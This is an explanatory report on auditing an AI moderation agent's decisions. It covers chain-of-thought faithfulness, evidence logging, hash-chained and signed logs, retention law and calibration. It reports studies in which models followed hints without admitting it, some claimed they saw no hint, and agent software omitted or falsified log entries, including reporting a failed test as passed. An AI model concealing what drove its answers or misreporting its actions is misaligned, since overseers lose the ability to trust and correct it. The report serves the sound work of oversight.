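In most of the published experiments, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

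This line of research grew quickly in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options influenced models' answers without a matching change in their stated reasoning. Other researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless text, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

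*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that current reasoning models, which developers train to write long working text, are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. Measured rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the models acknowledged the influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Differences in measurement may explain part of the spread, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

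Where the model mentions the hint also matters for a decision log, because a short rationale is part of the answer and working text is not. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the working text in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A log of the answers alone would therefore have contained none of these words in about two-thirds of cases, and even a log of both texts would have contained none in more than one in ten.

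A model's working text and its answer can differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of admitting hints in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%, but in 92.5% of its cases in the keyword count, the words that signal an admission appeared in the working text and not in the answer. The count is crude because a model can admit a hint in other words, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Even so, the count would have to miss many paraphrases to account for a gap this large.

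*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the premise of these tests and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. By that argument, the agent's reasoning about the shop was faithful even though it left out the security team, because the address did influence the verdict. This is a fair defence of the reason the agent gave, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know why the agent believed an unverified complaint.

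What a model leaves out can also depend on the kind of hint. In an experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time across 445 logic puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using one. So if the agent's reasons included the sentence "I did not consider who sent the complaint", the company shouldn't treat it as proof. Developers' own research, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite, likewise suggests that reasoning text doesn't always reflect what drove a model's answer.

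The agent's working text can still be useful. If it says that the complaint looks credible because it comes from the bank, the company has a good lead and can test it by rerunning the case. If the text doesn't mention the sender, the company has learned very little about whether the sender influenced the agent.

### Recording evidence beside the reasons

Because stated reasons are unreliable, a decision record should also contain the exact terms of each search the agent ran, what each search returned, and which of those results the verdict cites. The company's software can record the searches and results without relying on the agent's account. The citations come from the agent, but anyone can compare them with the stored results.

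In the shop's case, the agent had fetched the page's source code, which named the bank's own payment plug-in, but it cited only the screenshot and the address in its verdict. If the record includes the citations, an investigator can see within minutes that the agent had the source code, which cleared the shop, and didn't cite it. An investigator who read only the rationale would not know that the agent had the source code.

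*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much can depend on an agent's searches. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They used 1,247 of the resulting security alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to a human. The researchers compared five approaches, all using GPT-4.1, which ranged from a single pass with a few searches to a majority vote among three investigations. In two of the approaches, the agent reviewed its own decision.

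The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. One of these four, in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% when it found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert, without checking whether they had searched in the right place.

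Overall accuracy figures can conceal this habit because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so about 18% of these dismissals were wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues could find the pattern because their software recorded a search with no matches as an empty result and a rejected search as an error. If it had stored only the records that searches returned, these investigations would have had no evidence entries, and a reader couldn't have told whether the agent had searched too narrowly, the search tool had failed, or the agent had never searched. With the empty results in the log, an analyst can pull out all 1,148 of these dismissals and have someone check them first.

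The finding is a correlation, and alerts with no search results may have been harder to judge. The main comparison also used a single attack scenario and a model from April 2025, so newer agents may do better. A company can check whether its own agent does better only if its log records empty search results.

Every report the hosting company closes carries the same risk. In an invented example, someone complains that a dance school's account is sending spam. The agent returns "not abusive" with the rationale "No sign of spam from this account", and the system closes the report. The evidence in the record looks much less reassuring than the rationale.

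| Search | Terms | Result | Cited in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing mail | Sender is the school's main address; last 24 hours | No matches | Yes |
| Earlier reports | This account; last 90 days | Failed; timed out | No |
| Files on the site | Scripts changed in the last week | Two files | No |

The agent looked for mail from only one address, although someone who had broken into the account could send from another. It never found out whether there were earlier reports. It also didn't cite the two changed scripts, which might be sending the spam. A human who saw this table would probably reopen the report.

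The record needs to include the search terms even when a search returns something. In a second scenario, Tsegai and colleagues tested a system of their own, and it missed one attack because it had searched for a web path that occurred only once. The search returned only the alert the agent had started from.

The study also gives a reason to record the agent's first verdict even when the agent later reverses it. One of the self-reviewing approaches reversed 95 verdicts, 79 of which had been right. In 74 of the reversals, the agent had found no new record between the two verdicts. If a log kept only final verdicts, readers could not tell that the review had caused the errors.

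### Whether to store the full working text

People who design logs disagree about whether to keep the working text when it is available. Bengio and colleagues want agent developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved, so that people can reconstruct the decision later. In the shop's case, the working text might show that the agent noticed the plug-in and dismissed it because the complaint seemed to come from the bank's security team. A one-sentence rationale would probably omit this, and Young's keyword count suggests that such omissions are common.

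Stackwell, a website that sells help with building agents, takes the opposite view and advises companies to leave the chain of thought out of their logs. It recommends recording structured inputs, the chosen action, the policy that applied and a short summary of the reasons. It argues that nobody will use a log full of raw text and that such a log becomes a liability. Stackwell gives no data for this, but the concerns are reasonable.

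Privacy is the most serious risk of recording an agent's reasoning. Any detailed record holds personal data, but an agent's working text about a shop could also speculate that the owner is a criminal, which a data breach would expose. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that the logs themselves become targets for attackers.

The volume of recorded reasoning is mainly a problem for readers. If the hosting company's agent wrote as much per report as GPT-5.4 did per court case, 10,000 reports a month would produce roughly 13 to 27 million words, more than any team could read.

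Recorded reasoning can also give false assurance, because people may trust a verdict more when a long and careful text comes with it. Raina and colleagues' legal study shows why they shouldn't. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 an expert's description of how to reason about the cases, law students rated the steps of its written assessments at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95 without the description. But its forecasts matched the court's ruling in 77% of cases, compared with 82% without it. That difference is only one case out of 22, but the fuller reasoning did not make the forecasts more accurate. A model that forecast a violation every time would also have scored 77%.

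If a company keeps only short reasons, it loses the rejected alternatives and any influence that the agent mentioned only in its working text. It can't recover them later, because a rerun produces a new text and a hash of the old text can't be turned back into it. Keeping everything means storing a large amount of sensitive speculation, and staff may trust the record too much. Even a full record leaves out influences that the model never wrote down.

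A company that uses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic can store at most a summary of the reasoning. FINOS concludes that organisations whose provider hides the reasoning can't fully meet its strictest logging tier and should document the limitation. The decision about whether to keep the reasoning matters more for a company that runs an open-weight model. In Young's count, GPT-OSS-120B used the telltale words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers, so keeping only the answers would have removed every trace of the hints.

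The evidence supports storing the short reasons, the searches and their results for every report. Tsegai and colleagues' own system shows what a reviewer can do with this material. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent overturned 31 of the 1,247 proposals, and all 31 reversals were correct.

If the hosting company can obtain the working text, it should keep it in a separate, restricted store for suspensions that no human reviewed, because mistakes there do customers the most damage. It should do the same for a random sample of the reports it closes, because mistakes there are less likely to draw complaints. The owner of a suspended shop will complain and prompt a review, but the dance school may never learn that its account is sending spam.

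## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and lawful

A log can be unreliable in three ways. The hosting company's log may have no record of a suspension, a record that someone edited in October to hide a mistake made in September, or a record that was never edited but was false from the start. The "tamper-proof logs" that some vendors promise address only the second problem.

| Property | What it means | What supports it |
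|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every decision has a record | A second record of the same events, which the agent doesn't control and someone compares with the log |
| Unaltered | Each record is as the software first wrote it | Hash chains, signatures and fingerprints held outside the company |
| True | The record describes what happened | Evidence from another source, such as the account service's own log |

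A record is accurate if it shows the verdict the agent returned, even if that verdict was wrong. The shop was innocent, but its record is accurate if the agent returned "abusive" with a confidence of 0.95.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical log that is unaltered but may be incomplete. An agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, recorded four from the agent's account. Checking the signatures again won't reveal whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

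### Who writes the record

Sharif's internet draft lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels. From the third level up, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that records each of the agent's requests before passing it on. It doesn't require one, so a log written by the agent can still follow the format at those levels. If a gateway is used, its records must name the gateway as the recorder, and the gateway should sign them with its own key.

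The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a second model from another company also found none.

One of these frameworks, the coding agent SWE-agent, unintentionally omits some model replies from its records. It accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

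Dai and colleagues noticed because they kept a second record, outside the agent's software, of the messages to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They compared the two records in both directions. An entry found only in the second record suggests an omission, and one found only in the agent's record suggests an invention or a rewrite. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Groups of three people who read a different set of 115 altered records without a second record flagged only 37% by majority vote.

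The second record needs both the messages to the model and the exit codes of the programs. In 11 runs, the researchers made the agent's software report a failed test as passed, both in the log and to the model. The messages to the model therefore matched the log, but the test program's exit code showed the failure every time. All of these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to other agents.

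A gateway in front of the hosting company's suspension tool would likewise record only part of a decision. It could record that the agent asked to suspend account 4471, but it couldn't confirm that the model returned 0.95 unless the model's replies also passed through it. It would record nothing when the agent closes a report. To check that closed reports are logged, the company can use the numbers that the complaint form assigns to all reports before the agent receives them. If the form issued 10,000 numbers in September and the log contains 9,988 decision records, the company needs to account for the other 12 reports.

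A gateway run by the hosting company is independent only of the agent, and the company still has a reason to hide an embarrassing suspension. Sharif's argument that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records may hold for a recorder run by an outside party, but it doesn't hold for this gateway. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that readers still have to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones.

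Zhao proves a related limit on what an auditor can conclude from the agent's log alone. Suppose the company claims that it never suspends an account below 0.9 without a human. If the agent left a forbidden suspension out of the log, the log would be the same as if the suspension had never happened, so the auditor can't confirm the claim. One authenticated violation is enough to refute it.

### Before or after the action

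Records written before and after a suspension prove different things.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Written before | The rule had selected suspension before the account service acted | Whether the suspension ran |
| Written after | The suspension ran at 14:02:11 | Whether anything checked the rule first |

Sharif's draft requires a record in advance whenever a decision blocks an action or passes it to a human. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it requires a record before any action that changes another system, and a second record that refers to the first should follow the action. Two records per suspension would be sensible for the hosting company too.

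The order also matters when something breaks. If the gateway writes its record only after the suspension, a crash between the two leaves a shop offline with no record of why. If the gateway passes on a suspension only after saving the first record, a crash can at worst leave a first record without a second. The company can search for these unmatched records every hour, and such a search would have found the malware site whose suspension timed out.

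A record's label doesn't prove when the software wrote it. The company could write both records at 14:05 and mark the first "pre_execution", the draft's label for a record written in advance. The draft forbids this, but proving when a record was written requires a clock that the company doesn't control.

### A hash chain on three records

In a hash chain, each record includes a fingerprint of the record before it. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, a formula that turns text of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The invented example below uses a simpler formula that readers can check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the account number and the confidence in percent, and keeps the last three digits. The first record has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation starts from 000.

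| Record | Account | Confidence | Previous fingerprint, stored in the record | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | 95% | 000 | 7 × 0 + 4471 + 95 = 4566 | 566 |
| 2 | 5120 | 84% | 566 | 7 × 566 + 5120 + 84 = 9166 | 166 |
| 3 | 2936 | 91% | 166 | 7 × 166 + 2936 + 91 = 4189 | 189 |

All three accounts went offline without human review. The second suspension broke the company's rule, because 84% is below the 90% threshold. An employee who wants to hide this changes 84 to 94 in the log. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of record 2 now gets a sum of 9176 and a fingerprint of 176. Record 3 still contains 166, so the check fails between records 2 and 3. The auditor learns that something changed there, but not who changed it or what the original figure was.

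The simple formula is easy to cheat, because raising the confidence by 10 and lowering the account number by 10 would leave the fingerprint unchanged. SHA-256 covers every character of the record, and nobody knows a practical way to change a record without changing its SHA-256 fingerprint. Even an extra space changes the fingerprint, so Sharif's draft requires all software to put a record's text in the same standard format before calculating its fingerprint.

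The chain is another reason to add outcomes as later entries, because editing an old record would break it.

### What the chain misses

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made the agent falsify that log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, while the outside record exposed all 28 falsifications. The chain also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the software had never written record 2, record 3 would contain the fingerprint of record 1, and the chain would still pass.

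Someone can also delete the latest records. Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. In a test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the chain detected changed entries but not entries deleted from the end.

The remedy is to give someone outside the company the number of records and the latest fingerprint, here "3 records, 189". Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with an entry that gives the record count, but anyone who can delete the last decision can also delete that entry, and the session will look as if it crashed.

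A more determined employee can rebuild the chain. After changing 84 to 94, they replace 166 in record 3 with 176. The fingerprint of record 3 then becomes 259, since 7 × 176 + 2936 + 91 = 4259, and every check inside the log passes. Only someone who kept the old fingerprint, 189, can detect the change.

Signatures make rebuilding the log harder. The recorder signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can calculate new fingerprints but can't sign the changed records without the secret key. This works only if the people who can edit the log can't use the key. If the company's management controls both, it can rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

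An outside timestamp keeps even management from backdating a fingerprint. The company sends its latest fingerprint to a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs a statement that the fingerprint existed at a given time. If the authority signed 189 on 14 September, the company can't later obtain a statement with that date for 259. The timestamp also provides the outside clock needed for records written before an action. A timestamp from 14:02:10 shows that the decision was recorded before the account service suspended the shop at 14:02:11. It doesn't show that the record was true or that the log was complete.

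Records made since the last timestamp can still be rewritten. The hosting company makes about 333 decisions a day, so a daily timestamp leaves up to about 333 records unprotected. Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the company can get one before each suspension and cover the other records once a day.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

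| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain plus a combined fingerprint for every 100 events | Both, with fingerprints published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Showing different logs to different readers | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

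The chain missed only changes to the final event, because no later event could reveal them. The combined fingerprints caught those changes because the simulated attacker didn't tamper with the fingerprints. An attacker who controls the computer could delete them too, and according to the paper, detecting a shortened log then requires a copy kept elsewhere. The last row matters in disputes because, without an outside fingerprint, the company could show one log to the shop's owner and a different one to an auditor.

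The paper's system publishes its fingerprints on a blockchain, a public database that no single party controls. Publishing one for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. Most companies don't need this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits. They also suggest that a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides have agreed to trust it.

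### Four levels of integrity and their cost

The integrity scale that Nian and colleagues include among their audit measures has four levels.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
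| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the entries without relying on the original system |

A log can reach a high level without being trustworthy. The aider logs that omitted or invented messages had a hash chain and would reach Level 2. A company that rewrites its log and signs the new version could still claim Level 3. Fingerprints held outside the company would catch the rewrite, but the scale has no level for them. A company should therefore state its level, who controls the key, who holds the outside fingerprints and what second record exists.

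The added delay is small at every level. Nian and colleagues measured the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The delay was less than 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of cases and less than 23.1 in 99%. These times cover the whole procedure, including extracting the call's contents, sending them to the checking service, scanning them for risks and applying the policy, so fingerprints and signatures account for only part of the delay. By comparison, a call to a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. If the hosting company's agent made five tool calls per report, the checks would take about seven minutes a month in total.

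Bindschaedler and colleagues timed only the recording step, on one Apple computer with artificial events. The median was about 48 microseconds per event with all protections, compared with 20 for plain logging. Every hundredth event took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the software also had to prepare a fingerprint for publication. Both papers report tests of their authors' own tools, but the results would have to be wrong by a very large factor for speed to justify leaving a log unprotected.

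### How long to keep a record

The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Article 19 applies to providers and Article 26 to deployers, and each must keep the logs under its control. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Both articles let other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, set a different period. Sharif's draft wrongly cites Article 12 for the six-month minimum, but its recommendation to keep high-risk logs for 12 months is reasonable. Colorado's SB 26-189, which also requires notices to people affected by automated decisions, requires the records it covers to be kept for at least three years.

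However, the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need them for a stated purpose. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data the law requires the company to keep and data needed for legal claims. The hosting company probably has no logging duty under the AI Act, so it can't use the Act to refuse an erasure request. It could keep the shop's file while the owner disputes the suspension, but would need another reason to keep it after the dispute ends.

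Different parts of a record can have different deletion deadlines. The analyst may need verdicts, confidences and outcomes for years, but not the complainant's name or a screenshot of the shop. If the company keeps such content in a separate, restricted store and puts only its fingerprint in the chain, it can delete the content without breaking the chain. For the second record, Zhao likewise advises keeping only the fields needed to check the claim.

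### Deleting content without breaking the chain

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls and deletes content this way. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The row stays, so the log still shows that a decision took place and how it ended. The row's fingerprint still matches because it never covered the encrypted content directly.

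Sharif's draft replaces the whole record with a marker called a tombstone. The tombstone keeps the record's identifier, time and link to the previous record, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. Replacing record 2 changes its fingerprint, so record 3 would no longer match it. To prevent this, the tombstone also stores the original fingerprint, 166, and the checking software uses it instead of calculating a new one.

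An employee could hide the forbidden suspension by replacing record 2 with a tombstone that cites an erasure request nobody made. The company should require a second person to approve each deletion, and should store the approval outside the log. A tombstone also removes the agent's confidence in its decision. If wrongly suspended customers request erasure more often than others, the remaining records will make the agent look better than it is.

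Some systems encrypt the content and destroy the key instead of deleting the data. The company has to destroy every key that can unlock the content, including any that the software could use to recreate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this method but don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR, because compliance depends partly on what the remaining data reveal.

### Why a hash may still identify someone

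Replacing an account number with its hash doesn't make the record anonymous. Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone can hash every possible account number and look for a match. There are only 10,000 possible four-digit account numbers, so at Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, trying them all takes a tenth of a second. There are far more possible email addresses, but the company needs to try only its customers' addresses, which it already has.

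The draft is inconsistent about hashes. It tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form", yet it recommends keeping a hash of the deleted content in the tombstone and describes that hash as irreversible. Someone could recover the content by guessing it and checking whether the hashes match, which is easy for a complaint that consists of a standard sentence and a customer's name, though hopeless for a long screenshot file.

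The company can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the content before calculating the hash. It stores the value with the content and deletes both together, including any backups. Until they are deleted, the hash can be used to check that the content hasn't changed. After that, someone who guesses the right name can't use the hash to confirm it. Where the chain's rows have to identify an account, the company replaces the account number with a random code and keeps a separate, restricted table linking the code to the account. The rows remain personal data as long as that table exists.

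Even after the company deletes the table, a row that shows a suspension for a fake bank login page at 14:02:11 on 14 September could identify the shop to anyone who remembers when its site went down. For long-term analysis, the company could keep the month instead of the exact time and drop the type of complaint. It should make these changes in a separate copy, because editing the original rows would break the chain.

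## Calculating calibration from a log

With a complete log, the company can check whether the agent's confidence matches its results. An agent is calibrated if its verdicts at each level of confidence are right as often as that confidence implies:

P(verdict right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

The bar means "given that", and the equation must hold for every value *c* that the agent uses. The idea comes from weather forecasting, as Chatterjee and Barber note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

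For an agent, "right" refers to the verdict at the end of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) applies the calibration condition to the whole run, because an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can leave an agent very sure of a wrong answer.

The log records the agent's confidence in each of the month's 10,000 decisions, but checking whether a verdict was right requires an expert. The company therefore audits 1,000 of the decisions, chosen uniformly at random. Experts judge these cases without seeing the agent's verdicts. A verdict counts as right if it matches the expert's, whatever the company did afterwards. The results below are invented and assume that the experts are always right.

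| Confidence | Audited decisions | Right verdicts | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 237 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 807 | 0.807 | 0.053 |

The agent's accuracy is 807 / 1,000 = 0.807. Its mean confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.860, so it is overconfident by 5.3 percentage points overall. The agent is calibrated at 0.65, so all of the overconfidence comes from the two higher confidence levels.

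### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence. Ranking is the ability to give right verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones, and it doesn't depend on whether the stated confidences match how often the verdicts are right. Three more hypothetical agents show how both differ from calibration. They return the same verdicts on the same 1,000 cases but state different confidences.

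| Agent | Confidence it states | Accuracy | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited agent | 0.95, 0.85 or 0.65 | 0.807 | No | 0.64 |
| A | 0.88, 0.79 or 0.65 for the same three groups | 0.807 | Yes | 0.64 |
| B | 0.807 every time | 0.807 | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 when right, 0.50 when wrong | 0.807 | No | 1.00 |

AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The audit contains 807 × 193 = 155,751 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 75,110 of them and ties in 50,431, which gives (75,110 + 25,215.5) / 155,751 = 0.64. Confidences assigned at random would give about 0.5.

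Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases a human should see. Agent C's confidence perfectly separates its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, but the company's 0.9 rule would never suspend anyone based on its verdicts.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) considers ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that a company can correct miscalibrated numbers afterwards, but no correction that preserves their order will improve a poor ranking. The second argument seems stronger for a company that audits its agent, because the company could make agent C nearly perfect by relabelling two numbers but could not fix agent B this way. A manager who sees only "95%" on a screen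 can't make that correction and needs the number to be true.

### Two scores for the whole audit

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and the share of decisions that were right, with each group weighted by its size. For the audit, it is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.053. This equals the overall excess in the first table only because the agent is not underconfident in any group. If it were underconfident in some groups, those gaps would add to the ECE but offset the overconfidence in the overall figure.

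The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right verdict adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 500 verdicts at 0.95 therefore add 440 × 0.0025 + 60 × 0.9025 = 55.25. The other two groups add 50.85 and 45.50, which brings the total to 151.6. Dividing by the 1,000 verdicts gives a Brier score of 0.1516.

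An agent can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy every time, as agent B does. The Brier score is harder to game because an agent gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability.

One number can't show whether a poor Brier score comes from bad calibration or bad ranking. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973, and that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses to examine language models' ratings of themselves, splits it into three parts:

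Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate.

| Confidence | Share of cases | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.88)² = 0.00245 | 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.807)² = 0.00266 |
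| 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.79)² = 0.00108 | 0.3 × (0.79 − 0.807)² = 0.00009 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.65)² = 0 | 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.807)² = 0.00493 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.00353 | 0.00768 |

Uncertainty is 0.807 × 0.193 = 0.15575, and 0.00353 − 0.00768 + 0.15575 = 0.1516.

Despite its name, reliability measures an error, so it should be small. It is the part of the score that the company could remove by correcting the confidence numbers. Resolution measures how far the confidence separates groups with different error rates, so it should be large. Most of the resolution here comes from the 0.65 group, which has a higher error rate than the rest. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent is right, and it equals the score agent B would get.

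The audited agent beats agent B by only 0.004. If an agent's confidence perfectly separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, its resolution would equal the uncertainty. The audited agent's resolution is about 5% of that. Its confidence gives some information, but it is a weak basis for taking customers offline.

Choosing a confidence score by ECE alone can also lead to the wrong choice on real data. Alves and Vermeersch compared ways of scoring a small language model's answers to 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a given passage of text. When they asked the model for its own confidence, the ECE was a respectable 0.07, but the resolution was only 0.012. A predictor they trained on the model's internal state had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but a higher resolution of 0.064. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every answer passed on the self-reported scores, and 82% of those were right,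 barely more than the model's overall accuracy. With the trained predictor, 76% of the right answers passed, and 95% of the answers that passed were right.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that three kinds of confidence had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But confidence based on agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence.

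### A 30% error rate under a label of 95%

The audit contains 500 verdicts at 0.95, and 88% were right. That looks like mild overconfidence, until the company separates them by verdict.

| Verdict at 0.95 | What happened | Audited | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not abusive" | Company closed the report | 400 | 370 | 7.5% |
| "Abusive" | Company suspended the account | 100 | 70 | 30% |
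| Both | | 500 | 440 | 12% |

When the agent suspends a customer at a stated confidence of 0.95, it is wrong 30% of the time, although that confidence implies an error rate of 5%. Each audited decision represents ten, so the company suspends about 1,000 accounts a month, and about 300 of them belong to innocent customers, compared with the 50 implied by the stated confidence. The pooled figure doesn't show this because four of every five verdicts at 0.95 are closures, where the agent is much more accurate.

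ECE doesn't reveal the problem either, even if the analyst calculates it separately for each verdict. The two groups add 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.035 to ECE, the same as the pooled group. The average gap is unchanged, but most of it falls on a small group of people.

The company should therefore check calibration by verdict first, and then by action. A wrong "abusive" verdict below 0.9 wastes a reviewer's time, while the same error above 0.9 takes a business offline. If the company changed its rule but not the agent, the error rate among suspended customers would change even though the agent's calibration stayed the same.

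Customer groups can differ just as much. Suppose that 40 of the 100 suspended accounts in the audit belong to online shops, many of which use a bank's payment plug-in. If the agent correctly suspended 20 of the shops and 50 of the other 60 accounts, half of the suspended shops are innocent, compared with a sixth of the other customers. That difference would give the company a reason to investigate the plug-in.

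Published results hide such differences too. Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.88 overall, but 98.5% of the questions came from one dataset. On the 164 questions from the other dataset, which tests common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.62. Versions need separate figures for the same reason. If one release is overconfident and the next is underconfident, the combined figures for a month that contains both can look calibrated even though neither release was.

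### How precise the audit is

Seventy right verdicts out of 100 don't prove that the true share is exactly 0.70. Another random draw might have produced 65 or 76. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For a share *p* among *n* audited cases, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 100, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.78. The number of innocent customers suspended each month could therefore be anywhere from about 220 to 400, but sampling error can't plausibly explain away the gap between 0.70 and 0.95.

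The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works well enough here but is unreliable for small groups. If all ten audited cases in a group were right, it would give an interval from 1 to 1, even though ten correct cases don't prove that the agent never errs. The Wilson interval would be 0.72 to 1.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. To estimate a share near 0.7 to within *d*, the company needs about 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / *d*² cases.

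| Precision wanted | Suspensions to audit | Decisions to audit if drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| ± 9 points | 100 | 1,000 |
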